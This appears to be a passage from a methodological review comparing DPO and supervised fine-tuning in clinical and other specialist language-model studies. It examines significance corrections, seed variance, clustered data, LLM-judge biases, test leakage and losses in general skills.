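For the summary task, GPT-4 both wrote the chosen answers and graded the models' outputs, so a model could get a higher grade by writing more like GPT-4 without selecting the clinical findings any better. The gains over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale. They are unlikely to be due to chance, but no physician rated the summaries, and the discharge notes were synthetic.

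Other clinical teams have built preference pairs around a particular kind of error. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes pairs in which the rejected answer is a model's first draft of discharge instructions and the chosen answer is a revision with fewer unsupported statements. Clinicians rated the results without knowing which system had written them, and two people separately marked the hallucinations. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Banerjee and colleagues used DPO to stop a model from inventing comparisons with earlier scans. GPT-4 curated those pairs too, but they targeted a specific error that a reader can check against the patient's record.

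### What the 0.01 threshold covers

Savage and colleagues set their significance threshold by dividing 0.05 by "5 total tasks", although the article reports four. They may have counted the two triage decisions separately, or kept the number from the preprint, which had a fifth task. Either way, they counted tasks instead of tests, of which there were 20 (five outcomes, two models and two comparisons per model).

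A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would set the threshold at 0.0025, and neither reasoning gain would meet it, but Holm's correction would keep all seven significant DPO gains. Including the preprint's fifth task would raise the number of tests to 24, and Mistral's reasoning gain would then narrowly miss even Holm's threshold. The summary and triage gains are statistically safer, but they have the measurement problems described above.

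### Does DPO teach "deeper comprehension"?

Savage and colleagues conjecture that SFT strengthens simple word association, while DPO "enables deeper comprehension" because it trains on bad answers as well as good ones. None of their tests measures comprehension separately from performance, and simpler explanations fit the results.

DPO had little room to improve classification, because both models already had F1 scores of 0.97 or more after SFT. The apparent contrast between simple and complex tasks may therefore only reflect how well the models already did on each task after SFT.

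The triage gains don't require deeper comprehension either. Each decision has only two options, so the rejected answer adds no information beyond the correct label. DPO may instead have changed how readily the model picks each option. After SFT, Llama 3 sent physicians only 34% of the messages that needed one. After DPO, it sent them 80%, but it also sent them more messages that an assistant could have handled.

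Results on the fifth task in the 2024 preprint are also hard to reconcile with the conjecture. The models had to identify the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values, in cases otherwise identical word for word. Both base models had an F1 score of 0.18. DPO brought Llama 3 to 0.27 (p = 0.79) and left Mistral at 0.16, the same as after SFT. If contrast with wrong answers generally helped a model recognise complex patterns, it should have brought some improvement here. The journal article leaves this task out.

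*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest effect of DPO. The team trained a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters, then ran DPO on pairs of right and wrong exam answers, as Savage and colleagues did in their reasoning task. The average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew from 0.10 to 0.54 nats, which means a right answer went from being about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to about 1.7 times as likely. Average accuracy on four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

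| Test | Questions | SFT | DPO | Approximate standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,862 | 29.7% | 32.4% | 1.1 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 57.9% | 58.2% | 2.2 points |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 33.9% | 34.9% | 0.7 points |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 26.6% | 28.1% | 1.2 points |

The standard errors follow Wang's rule of thumb. Only the MMLU gain is more than twice its standard error, and the paper once calls that change a slight regression, contradicting its own table. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make rather than adding knowledge. A wider gap changes an exam answer only if it moves the right option above the highest-scoring wrong one. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found more generally that wider gaps need not improve performance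 and can harm it.

### How much more computing DPO needs

On a single A100 GPU, Savage and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for 1,000 steps of SFT on the classification task and 50 minutes for the same number of DPO steps, 2.5 times as long. For summaries, the times were 50 and 160 minutes, a ratio of 3.2. The paper's abstract states that DPO needs two to three times as much compute as SFT, but the main text gives a range of two to four.

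A rough count of the compute explains these figures. Running a model over an answer takes one unit, and computing the gradient takes about two more, so SFT takes about three units per example. DPO does this for both the chosen and the rejected answer, which takes six units, and also runs the frozen reference model over both, which adds two. DPO therefore takes 8/3, or about 2.7, times as much compute as SFT. A team can avoid the last two units during training by calculating the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them.

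DPO also comes after SFT, so it adds to the training SFT already requires. It has one more setting to tune, beta. If Savage and colleagues tried every combination of their four learning rates and three values of beta, DPO took 12 runs for each model and task, compared with four for SFT.

DPO is usually described as cheap in comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as in the review by Vahdati and colleagues, which rates DPO as less costly. For a hospital, SFT followed by DPO is several times more expensive than SFT alone, though the sums are still small for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 2024 preprint reports that tuning one model of that size takes about 12 hours on one A100, and estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 16 such processors.

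### Planning infertility treatment

Liu and colleagues used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model had to read a patient's test results, ultrasound report and medical history, write its reasoning, and then make five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the treatment strategy (one of 11), the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries (one of 12), and the starting dose. The decisions in the training answers came from the patients' charts, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the reasoning.

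The team started with OpenBioLLM-8B, a version of Llama 3 already trained on medical text. They ran SFT for ten passes through the training data and used the result as their baseline. They don't report how OpenBioLLM performed before SFT, so the study can't show a gain over that earlier model. They then trained one copy of the SFT model with DPO and another with GRPO, and tested all three versions on the same 821 cases.

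| Decision and measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Treatment strategy, average F1 over categories | 49.18 | 46.62 | 52.99 |
| Stimulation regimen, accuracy | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, all matched | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
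| Starting dose, average error in international units | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

DPO's gain of 1.2 points on treatment strategy amounts to ten cases. Even without correction for multiple tests, it would be significant only if no more than about 20 cases had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The average F1 score, which gives rare treatments the same weight as common ones, fell by 2.6, so the DPO model probably did a little better on common treatments and worse on rare ones.

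The loss in diagnosis is far too large to be due to chance. The SFT model named at least one of the charted diagnoses in about 718 cases, and the DPO model in about 339. The exact numbers depend on ChatGPT-4o's judgement of what counted as a match, but it applied the same task to all the models.

A single training run doesn't show how typical such a loss is. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* gives some idea of how much results vary when only the random seed changes. Over eight runs with DPO and an added supervised term, the change in accuracy at extracting information ranged from −3.75 to +2.50 points. Accuracy at producing JSON, a structured data format, fell by 6.25 points in one run and 1.88 in another. DPO can therefore harm one kind of output more than another, but a fall of 46 points is much larger than any of these changes.

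### Why the diagnoses may have got worse

In their 2025 preprint *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues used the charted answer as the chosen response and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one. They suggest that the two texts were long and largely identical, which diluted the signal from the words that mattered.

Another likely cause is that many of the rejected answers were correct. The team chose 300 of the dataset's 1,678 samples because the SFT model had got both the treatment strategy and the regimen right, and about 700 others because it had made at least one mistake. An answer with a mistake could still contain several correct decisions. If the SFT model did as well on the training cases as on the test cases, most of the rejected answers also named a correct diagnosis. DPO would then have trained the model to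 avoid correct answers, as in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment.

GRPO avoided this problem because its reward scored four of the decisions separately. The reward did not cover the initial diagnosis, but the share of cases with at least one match still rose by two percentage points.

### What happened with longer DPO training

The main DPO run lasted one epoch, or about 190 training steps. To check whether DPO needed more training, Liu and colleagues also trained for two epochs and for up to ten, stopping early if the loss on validation pairs no longer improved.

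| Measure | SFT | DPO, 1 epoch | DPO, 2 epochs | DPO, up to 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.57% | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Stimulation regimen, accuracy | 63.70% | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Starting dose, average error | 43.88 | 45.12 | 55.50 | 58.45 |

This rules out undertraining as the reason for DPO's weak results with these pairs and settings. Standard IVF was the right treatment in 483 of the 821 test cases, so a model that simply fell back on this most common answer would have been correct 59% of the time. An accuracy of 12% means that the model had stopped choosing standard IVF in most of the cases that called for it, or had stopped giving usable answers. Training against correct answers could have that effect, but the article doesn't report the log-probabilities that would help to confirm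 it.

Early stopping gave no protection, probably because it monitored the DPO loss, which can keep falling during likelihood displacement. A team with a test of diagnostic accuracy on validation cases could have used that test to decide when to stop training.

Longer training doesn't always cause the collapse that Liu and colleagues call well-documented. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that when the model was free to move far from its reference, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), however, the success rate at avoiding a forbidden topic rose from 80.2% after one epoch to 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. That team used a beta of 0.5, which they suggest may have limited further change. Liu and colleagues used 0.3, so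 the difference in beta alone seems too small to explain the different outcomes.

### How GRPO's gain lost significance

GRPO's gain of 2.7 points on treatment strategy amounts to a net 22 cases. McNemar's test gave p = 0.020, which implies that about 80 cases changed, roughly 51 for the better and 29 for the worse. The gain would have been significant if this had been the only test in the study.

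But Liu and colleagues made nine comparisons across the three decisions with fixed categories, including some with a version of the SFT model that had treatment guidelines in its prompt. Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.118, about six times the original, because the original was the fourth-smallest of the nine. It would have had to be below 0.0083 to remain significant. The gain may still be real, since the correction doesn't change its estimated size, but the study doesn't establish it.

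### Which models the clinicians saw

Two specialists in reproductive medicine, who were among the study's authors, rated answers to 100 cases without knowing which model had written them. They rated only the SFT and GRPO models, so no clinician assessed the DPO model's answers. The "alignment paradox" in the title, in which a model scores better on automatic measures but worse with clinicians, is therefore a hypothesis about GRPO.

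On a five-point scale, the SFT answers averaged 4.21 for the feasibility of the treatment plan and 4.17 for reasoning, while the GRPO answers averaged 4.09 and 4.08. The 2025 preprint reported both differences as significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 from paired t-tests. The journal article used Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction on the same ratings, and the p-values rose to 0.06 and 0.07.

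The specialists also picked the best of three answers for each case. They chose the SFT model's answer 51.2% of the time, GRPO's 26.2% and the plan from the patient's chart 22.6%. One specialist preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of direct comparisons and the other in only 54%, so the overall preference depends heavily on one person. The specialists reported invented or irrelevant content in 18.5% of their ratings of SFT answers and 15% of their ratings of GRPO answers. Liu and colleagues consider neither model fit for clinical use.

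### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost everything except the size of the models, so no single difference can fully explain the results.

| | Savage and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model before SFT | General, instruction-tuned | Already trained on medical text |
| Rejected answer | A wrong answer or label, or a Llama 2 summary | The SFT model's whole answer, often partly or mostly right |
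| DPO settings | The best of several on a development set | One learning rate and one beta |
| What the test scored | One answer, label or rating at a time | Several decisions within one long answer |

The search over settings in Savage and colleagues' study favoured DPO, because the team would have discarded any run that damaged the model and so scored badly on the development set. That is a fair way to find out what DPO can achieve. Liu and colleagues show the result of one reasonable-looking configuration, and another learning rate or beta might have done better.

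The amount of SFT before DPO may also matter. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. DPO raised accuracy from 89.24% to 89.77% after three epochs of SFT, but only from 89.87% to 90.05% after nine. Six more epochs of SFT therefore helped the three-epoch model slightly more than DPO did. These differences are tiny and come from single runs of a small model. Still, Savage and colleagues' SFT models might also have gained from extra training, even though the team had trained each one until its validation error levelled off.

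The preference pairs are probably the most important difference. For reasoning, Savage and colleagues paired the right exam answer with a wrong option, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer was nearly always appropriate. Training on Liu and colleagues' pairs often lowered the probability of correct decisions along with the mistakes. They already had the charted answers, so before training they could have counted how often each decision in the rejected answers was correct.

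## What can a significant result still get wrong?

Even if a paired test finds a significant gain, DPO may not have caused it, and a second training run may not reproduce it. The p-value can also be wrong, for example if hundreds of test sentences come from the same few patients.

### Did the rejected answers cause the gain?

Savage and colleagues' exam results do not show whether DPO's gain came from the rejected answers or from extra training. A matched control is another copy of the SFT model, trained further with SFT on the chosen answers, with the same number of steps and an equal search over training settings. The difference in score between this control and the DPO model estimates how much the rejected answers added.

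Ettinger and colleagues ran a control of this kind for Olmo 3. Further SFT on the chosen answers, written by a 32-billion-parameter model, lowered the SFT model's score on every test. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a rejected answer from a much weaker model, raised its scores in mathematics and code. Extra training on the chosen answers therefore can't explain that gain.

Other datasets may give a different result. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a theorem to predict that DPO will behave much like SFT on the chosen answers if those answers stay fixed while the model being trained generates the rejected ones. In the Hindi translation study by Dhaipule and colleagues, SFT on the post-edits did better than standard DPO.

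Controls can also show whether a side effect comes from the content of the training answers or from further training of any kind. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) used SFT to make a model's Korean shorter and less reliant on lists. Han then tested it on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social stereotypes, using questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. The tuned model named a person more often than the instruction-tuned base model did, by an average of 0.8 percentage points over three training runs. In a control trained on the original long answers, with the same prompts, settings and number of examples, the rate fell by 1.5 points, so the rise came from the edited answers.

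A further control was less clear. Han cut the long answers to the length of the edited ones, and the result fell between the other two. But cutting also reduced the share of answers with clarifying questions from 33.7% to 8.7%, so the control changed more than length.

Gains can also come from the answer format. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues, 2026) uses continued pretraining and SFT, without DPO, to improve Qwen3 models in Tajik. On 900 four-option reading questions, where guessing would score 25%, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 27.3%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.9 to 7.8 points. The original model answered "A" to 95% of the questions, while the tuned model gave its most frequent letter 48% of the time. Saidzoda and colleagues therefore interpret the gain as a change in letter preference, not better understanding.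 Rotating the options so that each correct answer appears under every letter would reduce this problem.

### Would a second training run give the same result?

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. A number called the seed controls these choices, and changing it produces a somewhat different model. Paired tests over items treat the trained model as fixed. Saidzoda and colleagues point out that they trained each model once, so their intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation in training. Most DPO results on specialist text have the same limitation.

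Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT to teach models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they treated small differences in accuracy as evidence about their training data, and built five more datasets in response. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had interpreted. In the weakest run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

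The standard deviation over the three runs was 4.4 points. They calculated that, with that much noise, confirming their largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These run counts are rough because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

A significant difference can disappear on retraining. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, used SFT to train a model to pick which of three statements matched a picture. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%, and the interval for the change excluded zero. When they retrained at both sizes with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97% and 4.03%.

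Preference training has varied less between random seeds in the few studies that measured this. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained a model to describe another model's internal activations in words, DPO raised the two main scores by 0.089 and 0.070 over SFT, and these gains had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009 over five seeds. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 3.9 to 5.7 points and standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, results varied less between seeds after DPO than after SFT. But in the eight runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, one ability improved or declined depending on the seed.

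Researchers can roughly combine both kinds of uncertainty in one standard error:

standard error of the gain ≈ √(SE_items² + s_runs² / R)

SE_items is the standard error from the test items, s_runs is the standard deviation of the gain between training runs, and R is the number of runs. In the earlier McNemar example, the DPO model gained 9 points with a standard error of 3.5. If s_runs were 4 points, the full standard error for a single run would be 5.3, and the interval would run from about −1 to 19. If five runs averaged a 9-point gain, the interval would run from about 1 to 17. More runs can't reduce the standard error below 3.5, because every run is tested on the same 200 prompts.

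Which training stages a team needs to repeat depends on its claim. Repeating only DPO from one SFT model shows how reliably DPO improves that model. To show that SFT followed by DPO works in general, the team has to repeat both stages and compare each DPO model with the SFT model from the same run.

### Many sentences from one patient

The usual tests also assume that each item gives independent evidence. Sentences from one discharge note share a patient, a writer and a set of diagnoses, so a model that handles one badly may handle the others badly too. Such groups are called clusters. Miller's other examples are several questions about one passage and one question translated into many languages.

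*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much clusters inflate the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. For a paired test, ρ is the correlation between their score differences. Suppose the 300 rated notes in the earlier example came from 20 patients, with 15 notes each, and ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 14 = 3.8, so the 300 notes give about as much information as 79 independent ones. The standard error almost doubles, t falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and p rises from 0.02 to about 0.2.

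In practice, researchers can calculate a clustered standard error without estimating ρ. Write d for the DPO model's rating minus the base model's on one note, and d̄ for the average of d over all n notes. Then

clustered standard error = √[sum over patients of (sum of d − d̄ over that patient's notes)²] / n

A patient's differences are added together before squaring, so they increase the result if they all lie on the same side of the average and partly cancel if they lie on both sides. The alternative is to bootstrap by cluster, which means repeatedly drawing whole patients at random with replacement, with all their notes, and recalculating the gain each time. The *evalci* library offers this method.

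The 8,139 KoBBQ questions Han used come from only 264 templates. McNemar's test, which treated the questions as independent, found a significant rise in the answer rate for each of the three style-tuned models. When Han resampled whole templates instead, the intervals for two of the three models included zero. The gap between the style-tuned models and the control was larger, and it remained significant in all nine comparisons.

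In Ahmadi, Shi and Banad (2026), *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*, the clusters are people. The system chooses which questions about mood and daily life to ask someone next, and when. The team trained an instruction-tuned Gemma model with SFT, then with DPO on 20 preference pairs from one expert, who was also an author of the study. An LLM judge compared the DPO and SFT models on 75 cases. The DPO model scored 0.520, where 0.5 means no preference, and resampling by participant gave a range of 0.486 to 0.556.

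That is a null result, and the range is probably too narrow. The 75 cases came from only eight participants, and the researchers call their ranges descriptive. According to *GYROval*, cluster-based standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy. Neither method can replace data from more people. A hospital would learn more from 300 notes if they came from 300 patients than if they came from 20 patients with 15 each.

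### Order, length and self-preference in LLM judges

A biased judge can produce a significant result even when the two models are equally good. Suppose an LLM judge compares 200 pairs of equally good notes, always sees the DPO model's note first, and picks the first note 60% of the time. The DPO model would win by about 120 to 80, and that score gives p = 0.006 in a sign test. Adding more pairs would typically make the p-value smaller without removing the bias.

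Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes any constant advantage for one position. Ahmadi and colleagues counted a win only if the DPO model won both times, and gave half a point for a tie or a disagreement. The judge reached the same verdict in both orders for 74.7% of the 75 cases, so its verdict changed with the order in about 19. In eight comparisons with other models, agreement between the two orders ranged from 66.7% to 96%. Swapping the order can't make an inconsistent judge reliable, and each disagreement pulls the score towards 0.5.

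Length is harder to control because tuning often changes it. Han also measured how often the model's answers about investments included expected warnings, for example that investors can lose their money. After style tuning, the rate fell by about 22 percentage points, and the answers were far shorter. Han first tried to correct for length with a regression, which reversed the sign of the effect, but rejected that result because the tuning had caused the change in length.

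Han then instructed both models to write answers of a set length. At 400 or 800 characters, the tuned model still gave fewer warnings, but the gap was only 3 to 5 points. At 100 or 200 characters, there was no clear difference. Han can't confirm from the records which model produced these answers. The scoring used fixed rules instead of an LLM judge, but the same design would work with one. A team could ask the base and DPO models for 200-word discharge notes, check that both complied, and compare the notes.

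A judge model's preference for its own writing is difficult to separate from quality, as in Bao and colleagues' comparisons with GPT-4o-mini. It can also benefit a model trained on the judge's writing, as in Savage and colleagues' summary task. A judge from another model family reduces the risk, though it may still favour polished text.

The most direct check on a judge is for experts to rate some of the same outputs without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to include both models, because a judge that agrees well with experts on the base model's notes may be less accurate on the DPO model's. Han used two automatic detectors for the investment warnings, and one measure of their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which model had written the text.

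Researchers can also use the experts' ratings to correct the judge's estimate. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 0.30 points across 2,000 notes. On a random sample of 200 of those notes, the gain is 0.12 points higher by the judge's scores than by the experts' ratings. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected gain of 0.18 points, and its standard error must include the uncertainty in the correction.

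### Leaked test questions and checkpoints chosen on the test

Test questions that appeared in the pretraining data can raise the scores of both the base model and the DPO model, so part of the benefit cancels in a paired comparison. If the questions appeared in the preference pairs, only the DPO model was trained on them, and its whole gain may come from memorisation.

The result of the questionnaire study may partly reflect overlap between its training and test cases. Ahmadi and colleagues made their 20 preference pairs from 22 cases that the expert had reviewed, and all 22 were among the 75 on which the judge compared the DPO and SFT models. More than a quarter of the test cases had therefore supplied training pairs. In a separate experiment, the team trained on 15 pairs and tested on five from other participants. DPO didn't change the questions or timings that the model chose.

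Han checked every training pair for 12-character strings shared with any of the 16,240 KoBBQ questions before running DPO on data about social groups. This check catches copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that contamination missed by standard checks inflated accuracy on translated benchmarks. For specialist text, the safest approach is to split the data by patient or document before making preference pairs, and to test on material written after the training data was collected.

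Choosing a model by its test score is a subtler form of leakage. If eight equally good models had test scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 2.8 points above their average by luck. Hoque and Hossain made ten submissions to their competition, and the best had an error rate of 3.5%. Three new runs with the same amount of data averaged 4.07%. The best prompt without tuning had an error rate of 6.2%, so tuning still helped, but by less than the winning submission suggested.

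The remedy is a separate development set like the one Savage and colleagues used. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise chose DPO settings and checkpoints by win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, without looking at final test scores. The held-out data must also be kept until it is needed. Saidzoda and colleagues set aside 3,510 questions on Tajik tax law but deleted them before training. In 2025 they judged their models by reading the answers, which all looked like progress because they were all in Tajik. Formal tests in 2026 showed that most of the models didn't understand Tajik any better.

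### What got worse outside the specialist field?

A test of specialist writing can't detect losses in other skills. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for statistics and also tested it on school arithmetic and science. The table shows the base, SFT and DPO versions from the training path they chose, with standard errors from Wang's rule of thumb.

| Test (questions) | Instruction-tuned base | SFT | DPO | DPO minus base | Approximate standard error |
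|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics (287) | 37.6% | 41.1% | 41.5% | +3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Arithmetic (1,319) | 64.4% | 54.6% | 59.0% | −5.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Science (2,357) | 43.6% | 40.6% | 41.8% | −1.8 points | 1.0 points |

The loss in arithmetic is much better established than the gain in statistics. The final model answered 72 fewer arithmetic questions correctly than the base model and 11 more statistics questions. DPO accounts for one of those 11. Zeng and Huang compared eight SFT versions, three DPO versions and five versions with further tuning on these same tests, so the best scores are probably somewhat inflated.

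The team credits DPO with restoring general abilities that SFT had weakened, and arithmetic did recover by 4.4 points. But about half of the DPO data consisted of mathematics pairs, so the model also had more practice at arithmetic. Without a control that gave the SFT model the same mathematics answers, the study can't show that DPO itself was responsible. When the team started from Llama models that Meta had only pretrained, DPO lowered arithmetic accuracy from 33.9% to 27.9% in one training sequence and from 36.5% to 27.0% in another.

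One reason to expect declines elsewhere is that the DPO loss doesn't constrain answers missing from the pairs, as Kim and colleagues showed. SFT can cause such declines too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning made every model tested more likely to give harmful answers. For one small Llama model, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

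Before training, a team can choose the outside tests and the largest losses it will accept, then use non-inferiority tests to check whether the model stays within those limits. Saidzoda and colleagues' main 8-billion-parameter model gained 11.4 points in Tajik reading, while its English knowledge score changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.3 to +0.9. That English result would pass with a margin of 4 points but not with one of 3. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with similar training lost 7.6 points in English and had no clear gain in Tajik reading.

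Mixing general examples into the training data may limit the damage. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept some English in their Greek data for this reason, and their models stayed within a few points of the base models on general tests in both languages. They didn't test the effect of the English examples separately.

### Would a stronger model with good instructions do as well?

Even if a DPO model beats its base model in every respect, another model may already do the job better. The comparison with the base model also depends on how good the prompts are. Hoque and Hossain reduced the error rate of an untuned 7-billion-parameter model from 9.2% to 4.2% on 500 development items by asking for the answer before the explanation and adding a checklist. Tuning on 2,600 examples then reduced it to 3.4%. If they had compared the tuned model only with the untuned model using the original prompt, tuning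 would have seemed to reduce the error rate by 5.8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

A fair comparison also gives both models the same information. Ahmadi and colleagues' SFT model chose more useful questions than eight other small open models, but only the SFT model received a set of questions recommended by a separate statistical model. When the team gave the untuned Gemma model the same recommendations in a separate test, it scored 0.003 higher than the tuned model on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommendations alone also scored higher than the tuned model's choices, 0.852 against 0.832.

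None of these studies compared its tuned model with a leading model of the time. Zeng and Huang, for example, used Gemini to write some of their training data, but their benchmark tables contain only versions of the small Llama model. In the terminology studies that did make this comparison, a general model did slightly better than Cohere's specialised translator, but GGLab's small tuned model beat GPT-5.2.

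For discharge notes, a fair comparison would give a leading model the same patient records as the DPO model, along with the hospital's style guide, its list of required terms and a few good examples. The team would refine that prompt on development cases as carefully as it tuned the DPO settings, then test both models on new patients. If the hospital wants the smaller DPO model because it can run on the hospital's own computers, it doesn't have to outperform the leading model, and a non-inferiority test with a margin set by clinicians would be enough.
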